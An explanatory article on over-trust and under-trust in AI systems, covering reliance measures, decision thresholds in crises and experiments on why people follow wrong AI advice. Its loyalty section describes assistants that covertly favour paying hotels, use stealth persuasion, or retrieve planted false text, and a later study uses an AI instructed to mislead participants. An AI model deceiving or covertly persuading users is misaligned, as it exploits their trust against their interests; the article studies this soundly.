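# Over-trust and under-trust in AI systems: reliance in crises and its exploitation

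## What does it mean to trust an AI system too much or too little?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to forecast floods, help diagnose illness, plan journeys and answer questions on nearly any subject. They sometimes trust these systems too much and act on mistaken output, or trust them too little and disregard output that would have helped. Engineers and psychologists were studying both errors in cockpits, ships and factories long before chatbots existed, and called the subject trust in automation. The errors do the most harm where a decision is hard to undo, as in an emergency, a hospital or a war. People who stand to gain from what a user believes can also exploit them.

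In one invented case, a man who lives beside a river gets a phone alert at two in the morning. A forecasting model has correctly predicted that the river will overflow its bank before dawn. But no flood followed an alert in the spring, and the water outside looks low, so he goes back to bed. In a second invented case, a woman leaving home ahead of a wildfire asks a chatbot for the safest way out. It promptly gives a well-written answer, but the road it recommends closed an hour ago. She takes that road, although the local radio station is reading out the closures.

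### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The man may have trusted too little and the woman too much, but we cannot tell from their behaviour alone. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work on AI still builds on, treated trust as an attitude, roughly a person's belief that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and covers how well it performs and whose interests it serves. Over-trust means believing a system is better at a task than it is, and under-trust means believing it is worse.

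Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can occur in any combination. Peters and Visser argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) that a system's trustworthiness influences trust but doesn't determine it, since a person's expertise, personality and culture also have an effect. Trust doesn't determine reliance either. The man by the river might believe the forecast completely and stay because he has no car. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The woman might think chatbots unreliable and follow the route anyway because the emergency line is busy and she can smell smoke. Raees and Papangelis (2026) also note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system they don't highly trust.

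There is some evidence that people rely on AI despite low trust, even when they aren't forced to. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study whose participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally on advice from either. So a survey that finds low trust in AI gives little assurance that people will ignore it. Raising or lowering trust may also fail to address the problem. The man would still have no car if he trusted the forecast more. Peters and Visser argue that preventing over-trust takes more than making people less willing to rely on AI. The woman needs to be able to find reasons not to rely on this particular answer, such as the one on the radio.

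### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

Setting motives aside, advice is right or wrong and a person follows it or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance (the flood alert) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (the evacuation route) | Correct self-reliance |

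The table omits what the person would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when the user abandons a correct first decision for wrong advice, and failure to use the AI only when the user keeps a wrong first decision despite correct advice. Outside the laboratory nobody records a first decision, so a somewhat looser definition is more useful. Over-reliance is acting on wrong AI output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Under-reliance is rejecting or not using correct output that would have improved the decision. By this definition the woman over-relied, because she could have listened to the radio. If there had been no radio, no map and nobody to ask, the same drive would have been bad luck. Calibrated reliance means using a system where it does better than the alternative and not where it does worse.

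In a 1997 paper on how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". In current writing on AI, misuse more often means deliberate harm, so over-reliance is the safer word. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to blame every failure on the user.

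Whether under-trust or over-trust is the larger error can depend on the setting. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. They under-trusted the AI in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and over-trusted it in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, when wrong advice misled them. Mistakes on a quiz do little harm, and over-trust could easily be the larger error where people have different habits and mistakes have different consequences.

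Researchers often describe three tendencies behind these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, summarise the typical pattern, in which people stop using a simple algorithmic tool after even minor mistakes and punish it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. This need not be an error, since an algorithm that does better than people deserves the extra weight. These findings are compatible because people don't have a single attitude to machines. According to Anthis and colleagues, reliance varies with whether the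 task seems objective or subjective and whether the user can override the result, among other things.

### Why AI is harder to judge than an alarm or an autopilot

Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies with the function or mode in use. This hardly matters for a smoke alarm, which has one job and which a household can judge fairly within a year. But a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, will attempt almost anything, so its user would need a separate opinion for each kind of request.

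Those opinions are hard to form because AI systems' abilities do not vary across tasks in the way people expect. Researchers call this a "jagged frontier", because AI systems fail at some things people find easy and succeed at others people find very hard. Anthis and colleagues point to the calculator, whose abilities are also unlike a human's. It is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of anything else, but people use it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. With a chatbot, they fall back on what they know of other people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, an account of research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. One would reasonably guess that the friend also constructs sentences well, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes such intuitions about how behaviour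 carries over from task to task as "dramatically off the mark" for AI systems.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why a good average score is poor protection against over-trust. Gans compares a model's knowledge to pylons under a bridge, joined by planks that sag more over longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, for an average of 5. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should refuse to cross, although the engineer's figure of 5 looks safe. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the average underfoot to 3.4, which makes the bridge acceptable, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Similarly, particular lapses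 disappear as models improve, but the unevenness remains. When the pylons are placed at random instead, the gap under a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

The result depends on tasks falling evenly along the bridge, which real questions probably don't. People ask more often about common things, which training data covers better, so everyday users may meet fewer gaps than Gans's walker does. This reasoning doesn't apply to a question about the state of one rural road in the past hour. Gans also attributes both over-trust and under-trust to users' inability to see the gaps. They may avoid a tool that would be valuable on many tasks, or adopt it and use it for the wrong ones.

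How confidently an AI system words an answer is only a weak sign of whether the answer is correct. In tests on a multiple-choice knowledge exam, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of the answers that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, worded with strong certainty were wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was firm or hedged. Newer models have not clearly fixed this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six models' stated confidence with their correctness on a single unusual task, identifying an answer by its author's age. For Claude Fable 5 the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.12, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 gave higher confidence when they were wrong. Those numbers may not apply to flood forecasts, but they make it unwise to treat confidence as a sign of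 accuracy without testing it on the task concerned. UC Irvine (2025) reported work led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated how accurate language models' output was.

Frequent releases also make it hard to know how much to trust an AI model. An autopilot changes rarely, and pilots train on it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, tracks a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which the firm tested in September 2026. By mid-November, the firm was reporting on the next version in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). What a user had learned about when to doubt the older model was out of date, and little in the chat window would have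 shown it.

### What a crisis adds

In Gans's model, the user's payoff from using an AI is 1 − σ²/*q*, where σ² is the expected squared error at the task and *q* = (*B* − *B*₀)/*c*. Here *B* is the value of a correct answer, *B*₀ the value of doing without the AI, and *c* the harm done by each unit of error. Using the AI is worthwhile when σ² is smaller than *q*. An emergency makes errors more harmful, which raises *c* and lowers *q*, so a tool good enough for planning a holiday may not be good enough for planning an escape. But an emergency can also make the alternatives worse. If the emergency line is jammed and the neighbours have gone, *B*₀ falls sharply and *q* rises again. Advice to "be more careful with AI in a crisis" is therefore too simple, because how much to rely on the AI also depends on what other help the person has.

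There is also little time to check the AI's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that even skilled professionals over-rely on plausible but inaccurate output, especially when they lack the time or resources to evaluate it. Everett and colleagues add that people are more likely to trust AI when the task already takes much of their attention.

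People also lack practice. In Gans's account, they learn slowly, by using a model, where it is reliable, but most people will flee a fire or a flood once or twice in their lives, if ever. The man by the river had only one alert in the spring to learn from, and he drew the wrong lesson from it. His action threshold, the probability of danger above which leaving is better than staying, ought to have been low. Suppose that being caught in the flood is fifty times as bad as a needless night at his sister's house. Then he should leave whenever the chance of flooding is above 1 in 50. If the authorities send alerts when the chance is 1 in 10, nine alerts in ten will come to nothing, but he should still act on every one. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm had not considered how rare the danger was.

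### Competence and loyalty

A user has to judge whose interests an AI system serves as well as whether it gets things right. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) separate trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment with the user's values and interests, and apply both to the company behind it as well as to the software. In their example, a user wrongly takes an assistant's loyalty for granted, thinking of it as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, when its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The idea is older than AI. The grounds of trust that Lee and See collected include whether the other party has a motive to lie.

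Some philosophers object that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot properly trust it, because trust between people depends on good will and commitments, which software does not have. They may be right about the concept, but the objection matters less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people find it natural to speak of trusting an AI, though not of trusting the moon, and people who believe a system has good intentions can be harmed by that belief whether or not it makes philosophical sense. Second, the companies that build and run these systems do have motives, so a user's trust in an assistant's loyalty is in large part trust in those companies.

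Competence and loyalty also call for different checks. Users can test an assistant's competence by comparing its answers with the facts, but a disloyal assistant may pass that test every time. For example, it may recommend a clean hotel and give the correct price, but leave out a better hotel that didn't pay to be listed. Each correct answer gives the user another reason to stop checking, which makes trust in an assistant's loyalty valuable to persuaders. They can add personalisation, which means fitting a message to data about its recipient, or use stealth persuasion, in which an assistant argues for a position during ordinary use without telling the user.

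Systemic exploitation is taking advantage of many people at once through a system they all rely on. The system's owner might bias its answers to a common question, or an attacker might plant false text where a widely used assistant will retrieve it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that hospitals, public-safety bodies and infrastructure operators may all buy the same AI systems, so a shared weakness can cause failures in many places at once. They are thinking mostly of accidents, but someone could also exploit such a weakness deliberately. Asking a second AI system is a poor defence if both draw on the same source. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one, compared with 1.7% overall. The woman fleeing the fire could have received the same wrong route from two chatbots and become more confident in it.

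## How can one tell whether people rely on an AI system correctly?

The man by the river has an action threshold of a 1 in 50 chance of a flood, which comes from comparing the cost of leaving with the average cost of staying. Leaving costs a fixed amount *C*. Staying costs *L* if the river floods and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of a flood is *p*, staying costs *pL* on average. He does better to leave when *pL* exceeds *C*, or when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. With *C* = 1 and *L* = 50, the threshold is 2%. Over 100 alerts, each with a 10% chance of being right, leaving every time costs 100, while staying every time costs 10 × 50 = 500 on average.

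Suppose that a targeting system marks a vehicle as military, and that wrongly attacking civilians is 99 times as bad as missing a real target. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is military, attacking is better only if *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 99, so the officer in charge should attack only when *p* is above 99%. If the system is right 90% of the time, its advice alone does not justify an attack. A hundred attacks would hit 90 real targets, a gain of 90 units, but the 10 wrongful attacks would do 10 × 99 = 990 units of harm. Correct reliance therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is as well as on accuracy, so a person can over-rely on a system that is right 90% of the time or under-rely on one that is right 10% of the time.

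The threshold applies to the odds given everything a person knows, including what they can see. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) treats an alert as changing a person's starting probability of danger, and therefore how much further evidence they should demand. After the alert, the odds of a flood are 1 to 9, and the man's threshold is at odds of 1 to 49. He has noticed that the water looks low. To justify staying, that observation would have to cut the odds by a factor of more than 49/9, or about 5.4. Low water at two in the morning would therefore have to be over five times as common on alert nights that stay dry as on alert nights that end in a flood. It probably isn't, since a river that overflows before dawn may look harmless a few hours earlier.

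### Scoring reliance in experiments

Researchers usually study reliance with sets of questions whose answers they already know. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose asking people for a first answer, showing them the AI's advice and then asking for a final answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

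The other four combinations yield two scores. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which the person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which the person keeps a right first answer when the advice was wrong. The following example shows both scores for an invented person who judges 200 cases.

| Before the final answer | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
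|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 110 | Keeps the answer | 110 |
| Only the AI right | 50 | Switches in 30 | 30 |
| Only the person right | 30 | Stands firm in 18 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **158 (79%)** |

Both scores are 60%. The person would have got 70% right unaided, so the advice has helped. But the AI alone gets 80%, which means that copying all its answers would have been slightly better than thinking about them. Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or themselves would reach 95%.

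According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person and an AI together outperform either alone only when the person correctly overrides wrong advice more often than they reject right advice. Here the person overrode wrong advice 18 times and rejected right advice 20 times, so the pair falls just short. Resisting wrong advice in three more cases would have been enough.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, participants scored about 30% on relative AI reliance and 72% on relative self-reliance. The 30% score is weak evidence that people would severely under-rely on the system at its usual accuracy of 86%, because the researchers picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. They also acknowledge that asking people to answer first may anchor them to that answer, which would lower the score further.

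Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are each of little use without the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance than explanations that pointed to features of the case. A researcher who had recorded only one score would have judged the examples an improvement or a mistake, depending on which score it was.

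### Why agreement rates and trust questionnaires mislead

A simpler measure is how often the final answer matches the AI's. In the worked example it matches in 162 of 200 cases, or 81%, but in 120 of those the person had agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. Counting only switches to the AI's answer removes that problem but leaves a worse one, because the count ignores whether the switches were right. The person switched in 42 of the 80 disagreements. With the same agreement rate and number of switches, final accuracy would have been 91% if all 42 switches had been to right answers, but 61% if the person had accepted the AI's advice in all 30 disagreements where it was wrong and in only 12 where it was right.

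A score that combines how often people follow right advice with how often they reject wrong advice can rise even if they get no better at telling the two apart. If most of the advice is right, following it more often will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to advice raised an overall "appropriate reliance" score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet it found no sign that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong, and they corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

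Questionnaires are even easier to use, but they predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how much they followed its advice was 0.425, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

A trust questionnaire also seems to measure how readily people follow an AI's advice, which is of little help without knowing whether they follow it at the right times. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified shapes or tried to spot fake images, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. Those who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). Their overall performance was, if anything, slightly worse. Similarly,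 Schemmer and colleagues found that trust went with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

Ratings and behaviour can also move separately. Peters and Scharlau made the advice much worse for part of the experiment and then restored it. Performance recovered, but trust ratings did not return to their earlier level. (The results section reports that trust fell when the advice got worse, while the abstract has it rising.)

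### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory separates the two things that a trust rating mixes up. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The other is the response criterion, the general readiness to accept advice whatever its quality. Let *H* be the share of right opposing advice that a person follows, and *F* the share of wrong opposing advice that they follow. Then

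*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A sensitivity *d*′ of zero means that the person cannot tell good advice from bad at all. A negative *c* means that they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive *c* that they lean towards rejecting it.

In the worked example, *H* is 0.6 and *F* is 0.4, so this person has little sensitivity (*d*′ is about 0.5) and no lean (*c* is zero). Because the AI is right in 50 of the 80 disagreements, they should lean towards it if all mistakes are equally bad. With the same sensitivity, the best possible lean would have them follow about 90% of the right advice and 77% of the wrong advice, which would raise their accuracy only from 79% to about 81%. Telling people to "trust the AI more" or "trust it less" can change only their lean. Raising *d*′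 to 2 with no lean would raise accuracy to about 89%.

The action threshold matters again when the stakes are unequal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, describes over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes" and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is, so the officer and the man by the river should set very different criteria even if they are equally good at judging a system's output.

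These estimates need many AI errors to be reliable. A person who encounters three errors and catches all of them scores 100%, which makes *d*′ infinite. The usual correction keeps *d*′ finite by adding a half to the number caught and one to the total, so three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Even with this correction, three errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When correct advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, they resisted it 80% of the time. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a *d*′ of roughly 0.4 and a *c* of roughly 0.6, so people were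 poor at telling good advice from bad and also leaned against advice in general. Because the AI systems were right in 77% of cases, leaning against their advice led to more mistakes.

But the problem behind the average differs between datasets. In one dataset of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have done much better by accepting more of its advice. In another, on the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%. People there leaned only slightly toward accepting or rejecting advice, so they could have improved much only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

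### Comparing people with the best possible decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the loss from each kind of failure. Their baseline is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. Their benchmark is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer more likely to succeed. In the worked example, the baseline would be 80% and the benchmark 95% if it were possible to tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

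They then calculate how well the rational decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. It would follow the AI in 42 of the 80 disagreements, choose all of those cases well, and score 91%. The drop from 95% to 91% is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely. The drop from 91% to the person's actual 79% is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases and is three times as large.

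By this definition the person under-relies on the AI, since they follow it 42 times and the ideal is 50. But they also followed wrong advice 12 times, which Schemmer and colleagues would count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues regard such results as a contradiction in the usual definitions. That seems too strong, because someone can follow advice too seldom overall and still follow it on the wrong occasions. The remedy depends on which of these problems causes more harm. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test, they found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal but lost very little by doing so. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making participants more sceptical of all its advice would have helped little.

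The benchmark can also show that an experiment is unsuitable. In one re-analysed study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. Therefore, no explanation or training could have made the human-AI pairs much better than the AI alone.

The 95% in the worked example is an upper limit, and perhaps an unreachable one, because it assumes that something about each case reveals whether the person or the AI is right. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random errors, which have no pattern. If every error were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI and accept 80% accuracy, and the person would fall short of that by one percentage point rather than sixteen.

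### What researchers measure in practice

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on which of these measures to use. Of the 22 studies they examined, ten used the relative scores of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used what the review calls the traditional view, in which any wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, regardless of the person's first answer. The other two used a scheme based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

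The choice of measure changes the result. In the worked example, the AI is wrong 40 times and the person ends up wrong in 22 of those cases, so the traditional rate of over-reliance is 55%. The person would have got 10 of the 22 wrong anyway, and leaving those out gives 12 in 30, or 40%. Two studies could report these different rates for identical behaviour, and a reader might attribute the difference to the AI or the participants.

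Laboratory scores may not apply to hospitals or emergencies. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used novices, seven used a simulated AI, and few followed how reliance changes with experience. Raees and Papangelis had excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so the wider field probably measures reliance less well than these 22.

Chatbots are harder to fit into any of these schemes. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot may argue for both options, or give correct facts but faulty logic, and that its influence may build up over many turns with no single moment of acceptance. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final draft, whether users open the sources, and whether they catch errors that researchers have planted. For subjective questions, they would count it as over-reliance when a person relies on the chatbot and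 does not achieve what they wanted. That standard depends partly on luck, because a person who followed excellent advice but failed because of an accident would count as having over-relied.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (October 2026) argue against making calibration the general aim. Their central example is an imagined hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual standard, nothing went wrong with the hiker's reliance, because the recommendation they trusted was correct.

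Benk and Sokol conclude that the usual standard is too narrow, because trusting an AI is a form of delegation, which is only one way of dealing with uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Calibration assumes a problem in which the options, the goals and the right answer are fixed, which decision theorists call a "small world". In a "large world", some of these are unknown or unknowable, and the AI may even change what the person wants. Benk and Sokol make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' benchmark, which needs known pay-offs. They want AI systems to help people work out their goals and choose how to decide, as well as recommend an option.

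The hiker example is a weaker objection to the concept of calibrated trust than it first appears. The tool was right about distance, but the hiker needed to know about safety. Lee and See's idea is that trust should vary with the function in use, so a hiker with well-calibrated trust would have relied on the tool only for the length of the path. The example is a stronger objection to the measures of reliance. If the hiker had first favoured the longer path, a researcher who took "which path is shorter?" as the question would have recorded a correct switch to the AI's advice.

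Their objection to fixed options is stronger. The threshold for the strike comes from comparing attacking with not attacking, but the officer may be able to wait for a second look at the vehicle, which could be better than either. Anyone who thinks of waiting can add it to the calculation, but a system that presents a target to approve or reject makes people less likely to think of it. No score based on accepting and rejecting would detect the omission.

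Unknown values are less of a problem than Benk and Sokol suggest, at least in these two cases, because a rough range is often enough to settle what to do. If an alert is right one time in ten, the man by the river should leave as long as a flood is more than ten times as bad as a night away. He does not need to know that it is exactly fifty times as bad. People may disagree about whether killing civilians by mistake is 30 or 99 times as bad as missing a target, but anyone who puts the figure above nine should refuse to attack on advice that is right 90% of the time.

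The objection holds for a question such as whether to leave a marriage. There may never be a fact that shows the advice was right, and a long conversation with an assistant may change the goals by which the person would judge it. Relative AI reliance has no meaning for such decisions. Benk and Sokol would judge them by how well the person framed the problem and whether the person chose a suitable way to decide, but they concede that this is difficult and offer no way to score it. They also say that calibration remains useful for well-defined problems. Many questions in an emergency are well defined, such as whether a road is open or a river will flood, even if the answer becomes certain only after the person has had to act.

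## Why do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

The woman fleeing the wildfire could have turned on the radio. In experiments, too, people follow wrong advice when they could have kept their own answer or declined to give one. This happens because of how people allocate their attention, how AI systems word their answers, and how seldom users learn whether those answers were right.

### A good record discourages checking

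Checking an answer is worthwhile only if the errors it catches would do enough harm to justify the time spent checking. Suppose that a check takes one minute and always finds the error. If one answer in ten is wrong, checking every answer saves time when an undetected error would waste more than ten minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, the error would have to waste more than a hundred minutes. People therefore have good reason to check less as a system improves, but they can easily check too little. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) connect their results in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* to older research on "complacency", in which people scrutinise an automated aid less as their trust in it grows.

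A more accurate system can do more harm if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. For example, if a system is wrong 10% of the time and its wary users catch 80% of the errors, 2% of its answers do harm. If its replacement is wrong only 4% of the time but users catch 25% of the errors, 3% of its answers do harm.

People who stop checking a system's answers no longer learn how often it is wrong. A system that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through twenty checks without an error. Twenty correct answers about recipes are also very weak evidence that the system will be right about road closures.

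### An answer in place of evidence

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The figures come from Marcoccia and colleagues, who ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model got nearly all of them wrong.

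The news report combined results from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from a single experiment with 310 people. The accuracy figures, 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it, pool the participants who had no money at stake. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

For every 100 questions, the AI's advice led people to get at least 18 wrong that they would have got right on their own. If they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have got at least as many answers right as before.

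In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. One of these experiments included a reminder of the payments before every question. Its participants asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. But they declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people with the same incentives and no AI. At those rates, a person would lose 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it. The advice also affected people who had not asked for it. When it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, participants with no money at stake declined 1% of the time.

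*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar results from Shaw and Nave, who let 1,372 people consult an AI while solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Accurate advice raised their scores, and faulty advice lowered them below those of people who had no AI. Consulting the AI also raised people's confidence, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" because the AI's answer overrides the person's judgement rather than supporting it.

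People may also defer to advice just because they know it comes from an AI. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested this with a game played for money, which they had outlined in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). A player either keeps a sum or hands it to a partner. Any sum handed over triples, and the partner then keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over 10 therefore gets back 15 or nothing, which is better on average than keeping the 10 if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to share. In one round the player gets advice based on the partner's past decisions, labelled as coming from an AI or from an expert.

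Klingbeil and colleagues found that knowing the advice came from an AI was enough to make people over-rely on it. People followed it even when it contradicted their own assessment and the other information they had, which often left them and others worse off. They received the advice only once, so they had no experience to suggest that it was better than their own judgement. However, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis that used a simpler version of their game, found no significant difference between advice from ChatGPT and advice from another participant.

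### People rarely find out that they were misled

The woman in the car will learn that her route was wrong when she reaches the roadblock. Most users get no signal that clear. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and said how sure they were. The questions were hard, and students in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each participant then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with an adviser, and answered again.

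The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table shows the share who accepted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Participant's first answer | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
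|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | Sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the most informative because it assigned feedback at random and the adviser had to talk people out of a right answer they were, on average, 95% sure of. With feedback, people relied more on a consistently helpful adviser (67%) than on a consistently wrong one (21%). Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of people and the helpful one persuaded 38%, a difference that may be due to chance.

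The 67% is encouraging evidence that people can learn from an adviser's record, but those people gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Feedback had shown them that the adviser deserved trust, which made its one error more harmful.

People without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. But noticing these errors did not make them warier of the adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment were poor at working out why an adviser had been wrong. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the AI was following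 instructions to mislead them. A user who cannot tell incompetence from disloyalty may keep consulting a disloyal assistant and allow for the occasional mistake.

Reliance also started high. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, so there was little room for that figure to rise with experience. When people can see outcomes, a few early results can strongly affect how much they rely on an algorithm, even if those results are luck. In a study by Ortner and Velthuis (2024), *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, people played rock–paper–scissors with an algorithm's help. They relied on it more after early successes and often underused it after early errors.

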